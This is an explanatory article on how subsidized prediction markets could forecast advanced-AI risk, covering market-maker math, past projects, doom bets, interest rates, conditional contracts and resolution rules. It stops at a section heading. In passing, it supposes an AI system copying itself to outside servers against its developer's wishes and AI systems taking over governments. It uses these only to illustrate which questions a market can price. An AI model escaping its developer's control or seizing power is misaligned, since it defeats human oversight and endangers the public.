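# Designing subsidized forecasting markets for questions about advanced AI risk

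## What a subsidized forecasting market is and why AI questions need one

A forecasting market, more often called a prediction market, is a market in contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. People who think the event likelier than the price implies buy, people who think it less likely sell, and onlookers read the price as a forecast. The method has a decent record on ordinary questions. The economist Robin Hanson, writing as Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, beat major opinion polls on US presidential elections about three times in four. Commercial platforms have since grown large. Kalshi and Polymarket had millions of active users by July 2026, according to Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*

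Most forecasting markets run on the traders' own money. In a subsidized market, a sponsor such as a foundation or government agency also puts in money that it is prepared to lose to traders, and gets an informative price in return. A subsidy makes most sense when somebody wants a forecast but few people would otherwise bet, as is the case for many questions about the risks of advanced AI.

### The contract and its price

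A Yes contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. In an invented example, the incident contract, Yes opens at 5 cents and pays $1 if an AI system causes a defined serious incident by 31 December 2029. Somebody must eventually decide whether such an incident took place, and that decision, called the resolution, determines who gets paid.

A trader who thinks the chance is 8% expects to get back 8 cents for every 5 cents spent on Yes, so they buy Yes and push its price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 2% buys No at 95 cents and expects to get back 98. Trading stops when nobody wants to move the price further. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the resulting price as an approximate consensus forecast.

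Economists have argued over what kind of consensus a market price represents. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders care only about expected winnings, so each stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At 5 cents, $100 buys 2,000 Yes contracts but only about 105 No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances only when $19 backs No for each dollar on Yes. A 5-cent price then means that 5% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 5%, but it doesn't show how far above. If those people are certain of an incident and everyone else puts the chance just under 5%, the average belief is close to 9.75%. If they put it just over 5% and everyone else thinks an incident is impossible, the average is close to 0.25%. In general, a price B is consistent with any average belief between B² and 2B − B².

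Manski points out that this interval is narrow near zero and widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. For a rare disaster, even a narrow interval can leave large relative uncertainty, since 0.25% and 9.75% differ by a factor of 39.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. In their model, traders dislike risk and bet only part of their money. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a trader's wealth, each trader's demand grows linearly with the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales then balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly equals the average belief, but in simulations with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the difference was typically within one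 point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared 1.4 million probability estimates from a football forecasting contest with market prices for the same games. Prices stayed close to the average or median estimate.

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Manski accepted that risk aversion changes the result, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's case a worst case. They disagree about whose assumptions about traders are more realistic. The evidence favors Wolfers and Zitzewitz at middling prices, but it is weaker at 5 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warn practitioners about prices near $0 or $1 when beliefs are widely dispersed or something constrains trading, and an error of one percentage point is a fifth of a 5% forecast. The error can go in either direction, since bolder traders pull the price towards 50 cents and more cautious ones push it towards the extremes.

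Even a price that perfectly averaged traders' beliefs would be only as good as those beliefs, and real prices also reflect other factors. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of contracts on economic statistics, lists compensation for risk, trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, limits on how much people can trade, and out-of-date quotes.

### Why an unsubsidized market may not trade

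All of this assumes that people trade. But traders can only win what other traders lose, and after fees they lose as a group. Someone offered the incident contract at 5 cents should wonder why the seller wants to sell. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) formalized this suspicion in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They proved that if risk-averse traders have already shared their risks as well as they can, and their rationality is common knowledge, then new private information cannot lead them to agree on any trade. Each side would infer from the other's willingness to trade that the other knows something.

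Real people bet a great deal, so the theorem describes a racetrack poorly, but it does show that a market needs people with some reason to trade other than knowing more. They may be hedging a risk, enjoying themselves, or overrating their own judgment. Whitaker and Mazlish argue that savers and gamblers stay away from prediction markets in *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, a Works in Progress magazine essay quoted at length in the blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”*. Savers stay away because these contracts do not build wealth, and gamblers because they find the topics esoteric and the wait too long. That leaves the "sharps", who profit from superior analysis, with nobody to profit from, so they do not come either.

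The essay's prediction about the industry turned out to be wrong. Hanania notes in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that a friendlier US administration let the platforms expand and that they became popular, but grants that some of the essay's larger points held up. The essay's reasoning still applies to a contract on a technical question that won't pay out for three years, because millions of users elsewhere on a platform don't help that contract unless some of them want to trade it.

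Most exchanges make matters worse by using an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that traders post for others to accept. If the best offers on the incident contract are to buy at 3 cents and to sell at 9, the forecast could be anywhere between those prices. The contract also has little liquidity, meaning that people cannot trade much before the price moves. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists thin order books like this one among the reasons that even strong market prices are not fully efficient.

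Posting offers in the order book is risky. If a trader leaves an offer to sell Yes at 9 cents overnight, someone will probably take it if news of an accident breaks by morning, but seldom otherwise. Economists call such losses to better-informed traders adverse selection. Hanson gives the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everybody else knows that they know nothing. An ordinary market cannot acquire any of that person's information, because nobody will trade with them.

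### How a sponsor's loss buys information

A sponsor can take the other side of trades through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every trade by a fixed formula. Someone can therefore trade on a question even when no one else is. The market maker can also lose money, and Chen and Pennock point out that traders gain whatever it loses. Traders as a group can then come out ahead, so even perfectly rational ones who care only about expected winnings should want to trade.

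Suppose the incident contract uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker in which the parameter b sets both how slowly the price moves and how much the sponsor can lose. With b at $10,000, a researcher who has good grounds for thinking the chance is 10% buys Yes until the price rises from 5 cents to 10 cents. That takes about 7,470 contracts and costs about $541, a little over 7 cents each. If 10% is right, the contracts are worth about $747 on average, so the sponsor expects to pay the researcher a little over $200 for improving the forecast. If the opening 5% was right, the researcher made the forecast worse and loses about $167 to the sponsor on average.

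If a second trader then pushes the price back to 5 cents, the sponsor owes nothing on balance, whatever happens by 2029, because the second trader has in effect taken over the bet with the first. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that in general the sponsor's cost depends only on where the price starts and ends, however many people trade in between.

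The sponsor of the incident contract can lose at most about $30,000, which happens if traders drive the price to nearly $1 and the incident then occurs. If the sponsor really believes the probability is 5%, and traders always end up certain of the true answer, the expected loss is just under $2,000. This subsidy can be too small. An expert who needs a month of work to get from 5% to 10% will not do it for $200.

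A sponsor can use a subsidy to fund an automated market maker. On a platform with an order book, the sponsor can instead pay liquidity rewards to traders who keep competitive offers open.

### From scoring rules to SciCast

Hanson built this mechanism from scoring rules, which statisticians had used since the 1950s and which weather forecasters and risk analysts later adopted. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and the outcome, and it pays best on average for an honest answer. It works well with one expert, but several experts give several forecasts, with no good way to merge them. Markets merge opinions but need many traders. Hanson's 2003 paper proposed that forecasters share one scoring rule in sequence. Anyone may replace the current forecast and collect the payment for the new one by agreeing to cover the previous forecaster's payment.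 The mechanism works as a scoring rule when one person uses it and as a market when many do. By 2010, according to Chen and Pennock, the logarithmic version was the standard choice for prediction markets and was in use at Yahoo! and Microsoft, among others.

The first large attempt to use such a market for public policy ended before the market opened. From 2001, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded work on a Policy Analysis Market. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* gives a participant's history of the project. Traders were to forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries each quarter, and combinations of these. The team had wanted to cover more of the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for judging afterwards how much instability had occurred. In an early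 trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated market maker in the laboratory, found it the most accurate of the mechanisms compared, and budgeted $50,000 to subsidize it.

On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference. Wyden's office, in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), described it as selling futures on "assassinations, political coups and missile attacks". The Defense Department cancelled it the next day. Hanson maintains that the charge of betting on individual terrorist attacks was false, though the project's website had shown the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample items. DARPA's announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), did not help his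 case, since it gave the program's purpose as predicting and so preventing terrorist attacks. It also raised the fair design questions of whether adversaries could manipulate the prices and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to stop the events being predicted.

George Mason University launched SciCast, a forecasting market for science and technology, in January 2014 with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), and people played mainly for points. The slides *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) report more than 10,000 users, some 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, or about one forecast per question every four days. Activity spiked dramatically when the organizers made small payments for it, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The organizers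 later paid for accuracy, which they first measured a few weeks after each trade. The blog post *SciCast Pays HUGE* then announced rewards for accuracy over four months, with $2,250 in gift cards for each of the top 15 forecasters.

IARPA, which funded SciCast, reports in *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* that the market beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%", which is a maximum rather than an average. The market went on hiatus when the main IARPA funding ended in 2015, and according to the encyclopedia article *SciCast* it had not reopened by January 2016.

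### What sets AI-risk questions apart

SciCast's questions included whether a DARPA program would enter its third phase by June 2015 and what Google Glass would cost when it went on general sale. Such questions resolve soon, almost anyone can check the answer, and winners can count on collecting. The incident contract takes longer to resolve, its outcome is harder to check, and winners are less sure to collect. A subsidy only partly makes up for these disadvantages.

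A subsidy helps most with the problem of hidden evidence. Much of the evidence about serious AI incidents, such as test results and near misses, is held inside a few companies. Outsiders who post offers in an order book risk losing money to traders who may know far more, so they have good reason to stop. A subsidized market maker keeps quoting prices, and the sponsor covers its losses. Up to a point, those losses are the sponsor's intended payment for information, but an employee who trades on an employer's secrets also creates legal and ethical problems.

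A distant resolution date is also partly a financial problem. A trader who buys No at 95 cents ties up that money for three years to gain 5 cents, so the price of Yes can stay too high even when most traders think it should be lower. The low probability makes this worse, because a Yes price of 5 cents is in the range where Wolfers and Zitzewitz trust prices least.

A subsidy does not resolve ambiguity in a question's wording. "Serious" and "causes" can each be read in several ways, and if traders expect a dispute over the resolution, their trades will reflect that dispute as well as the risk. The Policy Analysis Market had to reduce the area it covered because judging political instability was expensive, and judging whether an AI system caused a disaster is unlikely to be cheaper.

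Forecasting markets cannot predict some outcomes. Chen and Pennock give human extinction as an example of an outcome that nobody could measure afterwards. Nobody could collect a payout either, so even a trader certain of extinction would have no reason to buy Yes, and the price would stay near zero whatever people believed. The incident contract must therefore cover only harms after which a judge could still rule on the outcome and a bank could still pay the winners.

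## Choosing questions that a market can price

A sponsor can screen a candidate question by asking whether anyone could tell that the event had happened, whether the winners would then still care about being paid, and whether somebody already has information that they might reveal if paid.

A market can easily price a contract on whether any AI system will score above 90% on a named benchmark, a standard test of ability, by a given date. The benchmark's organizers publish the scores, winning traders can spend their money, and staff at AI companies know unannounced results. But high scores are only loosely connected to harm, so a sponsor who worries about risk may pay for an excellent forecast that is of little use for judging that risk.

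The incident contract does nearly as well, though its outcome is harder to check. A serious incident would usually leave casualties or losses that a judge could examine, dollars would keep their value after most such incidents, and staff at AI companies know of near misses.

Whether a market can price a loss of human control depends on how the question defines it. If an AI system copied itself to outside servers and ran there for a month against its developer's wishes, it would leave records for a judge to check, and traders could still be paid. If AI systems had taken over governments and companies, the judge might be deceived or powerless, and the winners might not keep their money or property for long. A sponsor can run a market on the narrower event but should not present its price as the probability of the broader one.

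Human extinction fails the test, since it would leave neither a judge nor a winner.

### What a payout is worth after a catastrophe

Many AI-risk questions fall between an ordinary incident and extinction, and there the payment problem is a matter of degree. Suppose a dollar is worth a fraction v as much to a trader in the world where the event happens as in the world where it doesn't. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about average winnings, believes the event has probability p and buys Yes at price q. If the event happens, the trader gains 1 − q dollars, each worth v. Otherwise the trader loses q dollars at full value. The trade breaks even when pv(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so the most the trader will pay is

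q = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

With p at 10%, that is 10 cents if v = 1, about 5.3 cents if v = 0.5, and nothing if v = 0.

| Trader's belief | v = 1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.1 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¢ | 5.3¢ | 1.1¢ | 0¢ |
| 50% | 50¢ | 33¢ | 9.1¢ | 0¢ |
| 90% | 90¢ | 82¢ | 47¢ | 0¢ |

To infer traders' beliefs from a price, an observer has to guess v, the value traders place on a dollar if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. If the incident contract trades at 5 cents and traders put v at 0.5, they actually believe the chance is about 9.5%. The price can also overstate their belief. A disaster that left traders poor but alive would make each dollar more valuable to them, and at v = 2, someone who believed the chance was 10% would pay 18 cents. For a moderate incident, v should be close to 1 for most traders.

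Extinction belongs in the last column of the table, where the price is zero whatever traders believe, so a low price on it is not evidence of safety. The market's track record would not be evidence either, because extinction contracts can only ever be settled as No, which will make the forecasts look excellent.

The same difficulty affects some very good outcomes. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) considers the extremes of "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which AI ends material scarcity. Extra money is useless in both, so in its model no asset price can distinguish belief in one from belief in the other. The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, adds a result that also applies to ordinary contracts. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which money still has value.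 The price of a Yes contract is such a ratio, because holding both Yes and No guarantees a dollar on the settlement date. So even with perfectly informed traders, the 5% on the incident contract would be a forecast only for futures in which money still has value in 2029.

### Bets paid in advance

Paying the pessimist first is one way around the payment problem. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as intact if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, or if everything looks normal, even though an AI might be deceiving everyone. Yudkowsky can spend the $100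 whether or not he is right, and Caplan can collect only in a world where money is useful.

The probability of doom that such a bet implies depends on the interest rate at which the bettor could otherwise borrow. Yudkowsky received a $100 loan and repays $200 only if the world survives, so someone taking his side who puts the chance of doom at p expects to repay (1 − p) × $200. If that person could otherwise borrow $100 for 13 years at 2% above inflation, they would repay about $129, and the bet is the better deal only if p is above 35%. The threshold would be 50% at a real interest rate of zero and would fall to zero at 5.5%, since money at that rate doubles in 13 years. Caplan describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%.

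Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colbourn, paying $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. His money doubles in under four years (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*), a return of at least 19% a year, so ordinary interest explains much less of the price than in the first bet. For someone who can borrow at 2.5% above inflation, taking Colbourn's side makes financial sense only if the chance of doom is above about 45%.

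These bets still measure beliefs crudely. Each one shows only that the two people's probabilities are on opposite sides of a threshold, and it may not show even that if they have other reasons to bet. The 2017 terms record, jokingly, that Yudkowsky hoped to use Caplan's winning record to help humanity survive. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which covers a bet running to the end of 2027, Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% once AI reaches general human ability. His opponent guessed an extinction risk of one in ten million a year, but two people who disagreed far less could have made the same bet.

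A market would need many such bets between strangers, so somebody would have to guarantee repayment. An exchange normally does this by holding collateral. But a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the catastrophe, so the advantage of being paid first disappears. Without collateral, the lender's rate also reflects the risk that the borrower will default even if no catastrophe occurs. Advance payment therefore suits people with reputations to protect better than anonymous traders.

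### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson looked instead for something that people would want right up to the disaster. His blog post *Refuge Markets* describes a hypothetical shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power and a permanent crew of experts. A ticket gives an amateur the right to a place there on a certain date. If disaster strikes on that date, the ticket holder may survive, so tickets should cost more when people think a disaster is more likely.

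Ticket prices would also move with interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposes to cancel out these influences by building a resort next to each refuge that is equally spartan but offers no protection. A subsidized market maker would trade one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would be the indicator of disaster. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

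Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, the refuge adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of being saved from a disaster that week, and buyers value being saved at $5 million. The refuge ticket then carries a $50 premium, making it worth 1.1 times as much as the resort ticket. But if buyers would value life in a mine after the end of civilization at only $1 million, the same ratio implies a risk of 1 in 20,000. The level of the ratio is therefore hard to interpret, but changes in it are easier. If the premium doubles within a month, buyers' view of the risk has probably changed more than the value they place on survival.

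One commenter on Hanson's first post objected that, in a real crisis, those in power would confiscate the tickets. In a later post, Hanson argued that prices can be useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honor its tickets. Using the prices to compare policies is a problem only if the policy changes that chance.

A more serious difficulty is that a refuge, though it might well protect its occupants from a pandemic someone designed with AI, would offer little protection against AI systems that controlled the surface and were looking for survivors. Refuge and resort tickets would be worth the same in that scenario, so the ratio of their prices would not reflect how likely traders thought it was.

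### Interest rates as a forecast

Government bonds already trade in enormous volumes without a sponsor. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a working paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that their prices contain a forecast about AI. People who expect AI to kill them or make them very rich soon have less reason to save. They therefore lend less, and borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate (the return above inflation). People who expect a catastrophe benefit by spending more today, so they don't need to collect a payout afterward.

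The simplest version is a textbook formula, r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including the chance of death), g is expected growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, if growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the interest rate rises from 3% to 31%.

To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues then used a forecast that gave transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. If it arrived, they assumed a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% annual growth. Their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect such AI soon or large profits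 were available to those who did. Halperin still held this view in March 2026, when the rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said this was the highest rate in 20 to 25 years, but far below what a real expectation of transformative AI would produce.

Another result from the same model matters more to a sponsor interested in safety. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Even if the theory is entirely right, the interest rate is a forecast of how soon transformative AI will arrive and contains almost no information about whether people will survive it.

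The theory also has weak points. Chow and colleagues show that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, but they warn that the data overlap heavily and do not establish cause. For the link with extinction, they had to rely on cases in which individuals' expected lifespans changed. Malawians saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It is less clear whether people react similarly to a danger they read about. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years.

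Fear of disasters short of extinction may push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues accept that people save more as a precaution when they fear losing their assets but not their lives. The Minneapolis Fed makes a similar point about households that worry about their jobs or their children's prospects. The incident contract covers this sort of harm, so growing fear of it could lower rates. The blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single formula for its effect on rates is doubtful.

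Recent evidence does not fit the simple story well. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations in which growth expectations rose, such as AI profits going to wealthy households that save most of what they earn. They do not think their data can show which explanation is right.

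Real rates have nevertheless risen. The 10-year US rate was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that their estimates of the long-run real rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around major AI releases. The rate rose by about one point over the whole period,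 which they call a puzzle.

Anyone who thinks the bond market is wrong also faces the payment problem. They can bet on rising rates, but they win only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this trade would fail in a sudden catastrophe. Borrowing at low rates and spending the money now would still work, but few people can borrow enough to move the price of US government debt. Long-term rates are reasonable evidence that investors as a whole do not expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years. They help little with more specific questions, and a sponsor has no practical way to make them more informative.

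### Smaller events as proxies

Most sponsors will end up asking about an earlier and smaller event, such as the one in the incident contract, and reasoning from there to the catastrophe they care about. The arithmetic needs two further numbers, the chance of catastrophe if the smaller event happens and the chance if it doesn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(incident) × P(catastrophe | incident) + P(no incident) × P(catastrophe | no incident).

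Suppose the market price of 5% for a serious incident by the end of 2029 is right, and a sponsor assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2% if such an incident occurs and 0.1% if none does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or just under 0.2%. Traders supplied only the 5%. Almost half of the total comes from catastrophes with no serious incident before 2030, and the market price doesn't help estimate the chance of catastrophe in that case.

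Errors in the price have a limited effect on the final estimate here. On Manski's most pessimistic assumptions, a 5-cent price is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%, but the final estimate varies only from 0.10% to 0.29% across that range. An error in the assumed link can change the estimate more. If the chance of catastrophe after an incident is 0.2% or 20%, instead of 2%, the estimate becomes 0.1% or 1.1%, respectively. The link could even have the wrong sign, because a frightening but limited incident might lead to strict regulation and make a later catastrophe less likely. A rising price would then be mildly good news about the long run.

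Traders could supply part of the link if the sponsor ran several contracts with rising thresholds. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, observes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by the same amount. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI incident with at least 100 deaths at 5%, and of one with at least 10,000 deaths at 1%. Each hundredfold increase in deaths then divides the probability by five, which implies a chance of about 1 in 12,000 for eight billion deaths. If traders put the second chance at 0.5% instead, the result would be about 1 in 180,000. A change of half a percentage point on a thinly traded contract thus changes the result fifteenfold, and no one knows whether AI disasters follow a power law. Such an extrapolation can show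 whether concern is growing, but its absolute level deserves little trust.

The earlier event can also be a forecast. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the outcome and presumably know more. Winners could then collect well before any catastrophe, though the contract would have to resolve without an observed outcome.

### Contracts that depend on a decision

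Sponsors often want to know what would reduce the risk more than they want to know how large it is. Conditional contracts seem to offer a way to find out. Suppose a market opens two versions of the incident contract, one that counts only if governments impose a pause on training the most advanced AI models by the end of 2027, and one that counts only if they don't. Someone who buys Yes in the first version at 8 cents gets the 8 cents back if there is no pause. If there is a pause, the contract pays $1 after a serious incident and nothing otherwise. Traders in this version win or lose money only if there is a pause, so its price should settle near the probability of an incident given a pause. Hanson proposed conditional refuge tickets on the same principle, to compare the risk of disaster with and without a policy such as geoengineering.

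Governments are more likely to order a pause when they have seen alarming evidence, so the difference between the two prices reflects that evidence as well as the effect of a pause. In the invented figures below, a pause halves the risk whatever the evidence is.

| | Alarming evidence (20% likely) | Reassuring evidence (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of an incident with a pause | 10% | 1% |
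| Chance of an incident without a pause | 20% | 2% |

The chance of a pause is 20%, and 80% of pauses follow alarming evidence. The chance of an incident given a pause is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Only 5% of cases without a pause involve alarming evidence, so the no-pause contract should trade at 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. Both prices are correct forecasts, but a minister who compared them would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

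If traders could see all the evidence the government sees just before it decides, the problem would go away. The two prices would be 10% and 20% after alarming evidence, and 1% and 2% after reassuring evidence. But governments and AI companies keep secrets, and a sponsor usually wants advice well before the evidence is available.

Committing to follow the prices does not fix this. In a decision market, the authority promises to choose whichever option has the better conditional price. The market then refunds every bet on the rejected option, because no one can observe how that option would have turned out. A trader who knows that the rejected option is safer may therefore earn nothing for correcting its price.

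Randomizing some decisions deals with both problems. Suppose the authority decides one case in ten by tossing a coin, and the contracts count only in those cases. The coin toss doesn't depend on how alarming the evidence is, so the price given a pause becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, and the price without one becomes 5.6%. The difference is now the true average effect. Every option also has some chance of being tried, so accurate bets on all of them can pay.

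The contracts have to refund all trades in the nine cases in ten that the authority decides in the usual way. If they counted those cases too, the prices would be about 7.0% and 3.1%, and the pause would still look harmful.

Refunds also make research less profitable. The researcher who expected a little over $200 for moving the incident contract from 5 to 10 cents would expect only about $40 if the contract counted only if a pause happened, and the pause had a 20% chance. With a pause chosen by coin toss, which has a 5% chance, the researcher would expect about $10. A sponsor can offset this with a larger subsidy, since most of it comes back in refunds.

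Governments are unlikely to decide on a national training pause by lottery. An AI company might accept a lottery for a smaller decision, such as which of its new models get an extra month of outside testing before release. Contracts on incidents within a year of each release would then have a fair chance of measuring the effect of the extra month.

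## Writing the resolution rules and choosing the judge

A contract pays out according to its rules, even if its title suggests something different. Polymarket tells users to read the rules before trading because the title only describes the question. Two contracts with almost the same title can therefore pay out differently, as happened after the 2026 Super Bowl.

Trading on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the game came to about $57 million, according to the law firm Steptoe. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance and paid Yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung. It froze trading and settled at the last traded price, so each Yes paid 26 cents and each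 No 74 cents. One Yes trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of such exchanges, and asked for about $3,700.

### The parts of a rule

The rules should describe the event in terms of things an outsider can observe. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran got stuck after the US and Iran announced an interim agreement. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, which nobody can observe on the day an agreement is signed. Motives are just as hard to observe. When US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The market resolved to No, which upset traders who had bet on Yes, according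 to a roundup of disputes in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. An AI contract that used the words "misaligned" or "deceptive" would likewise leave the judge to decide what a system was trying to do.

A numeric threshold such as "at least 100 deaths" is better than a vague phrase such as "mass casualties", but the drafter still has to decide whether to count people who die in a power cut after an AI system attacks the grid, and for how many weeks to keep counting.

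The event and the evidence need separate deadlines. If an AI system caused a disaster on 30 December 2029, investigators might need months to work out what had happened, and a contract that closed the next day would resolve to No. A longer wait for evidence ties up traders' money, so the evidence deadline can't be too late.

Naming a single primary source makes resolution quick, but it gives whoever controls that source power over the payout. Polymarket relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before resolution, the map changed to show the town as captured, a claim Astral Codex Ten calls definitely false. Polymarket paid the Yes bettors, and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the update "unapproved" and fired a staff member. A fallback source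 would normally help only if the maps had gone offline, so a careful rule also lets the judge disregard the primary source when several independent reports contradict it.

A contest between companies can obviously end in a tie, but the incident contract can create a similar problem if official estimates range from 80 to 120 deaths. Revisions are more common. Kalshi settled a contract on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure the New York Times published, although the paper reported a higher one the next day. Kalshi's terms for sports contracts are clearer. If a league changes a result before the contract expires, the changed result counts, and changes after that have no effect.

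Under the same terms, if the season is cancelled, every contract settles at a last fair price that Kalshi chooses. The alternative is to refund all trades, but that takes away the winnings of anyone who moved the price in the right direction. Settling at a price preserves those winnings but tempts traders to push the price just before a freeze, so an average price over several weeks is safer than the price of the last trade.

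A sponsor should also read the exchange's general rulebook, which can apply to every contract the exchange lists. Kalshi settled an Iran-related market at the last price before the person it concerned died, and in March 2026 it filed a general rule for settling markets this way. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the rule also lets Kalshi halt trading when it reasonably believes such a death is imminent.

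### A draft of the incident contract

With these parts in place, the incident contract might read as follows.

1. Event. Yes pays $1 if an AI system, acting outside its operator's instructions, causes a serious incident. Otherwise No pays $1.
2. Threshold. An incident is serious if, within 90 days of the system's action, it kills at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in direct financial losses.
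3. Dates. The system's action must take place after trading opens and by the end of 31 December 2029 (UTC). The judge considers evidence published by 30 June 2030 and rules by 31 July 2030.
4. Primary source. The judge relies on the published findings of a government agency, court or official inquiry.
5. Fallback source. If no such body has reported by 30 June 2030, the judge relies on two news organizations that investigated independently, or on the AI developer's own account.
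6. Ties. If a source gives a range, the judge uses its midpoint. A figure equal to the threshold meets it.
7. Revisions. The latest figure published by 30 June 2030 counts, and later changes do not affect payment.
8. Cancellation. If nobody can rule by 31 December 2030, Yes pays its average price over December 2029, and No pays the rest of the dollar.
9. Judge. A panel of three people, whom the sponsor appoints before trading opens, decides by majority and publishes its reasons.

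### Testing the draft on the incidents of 2026

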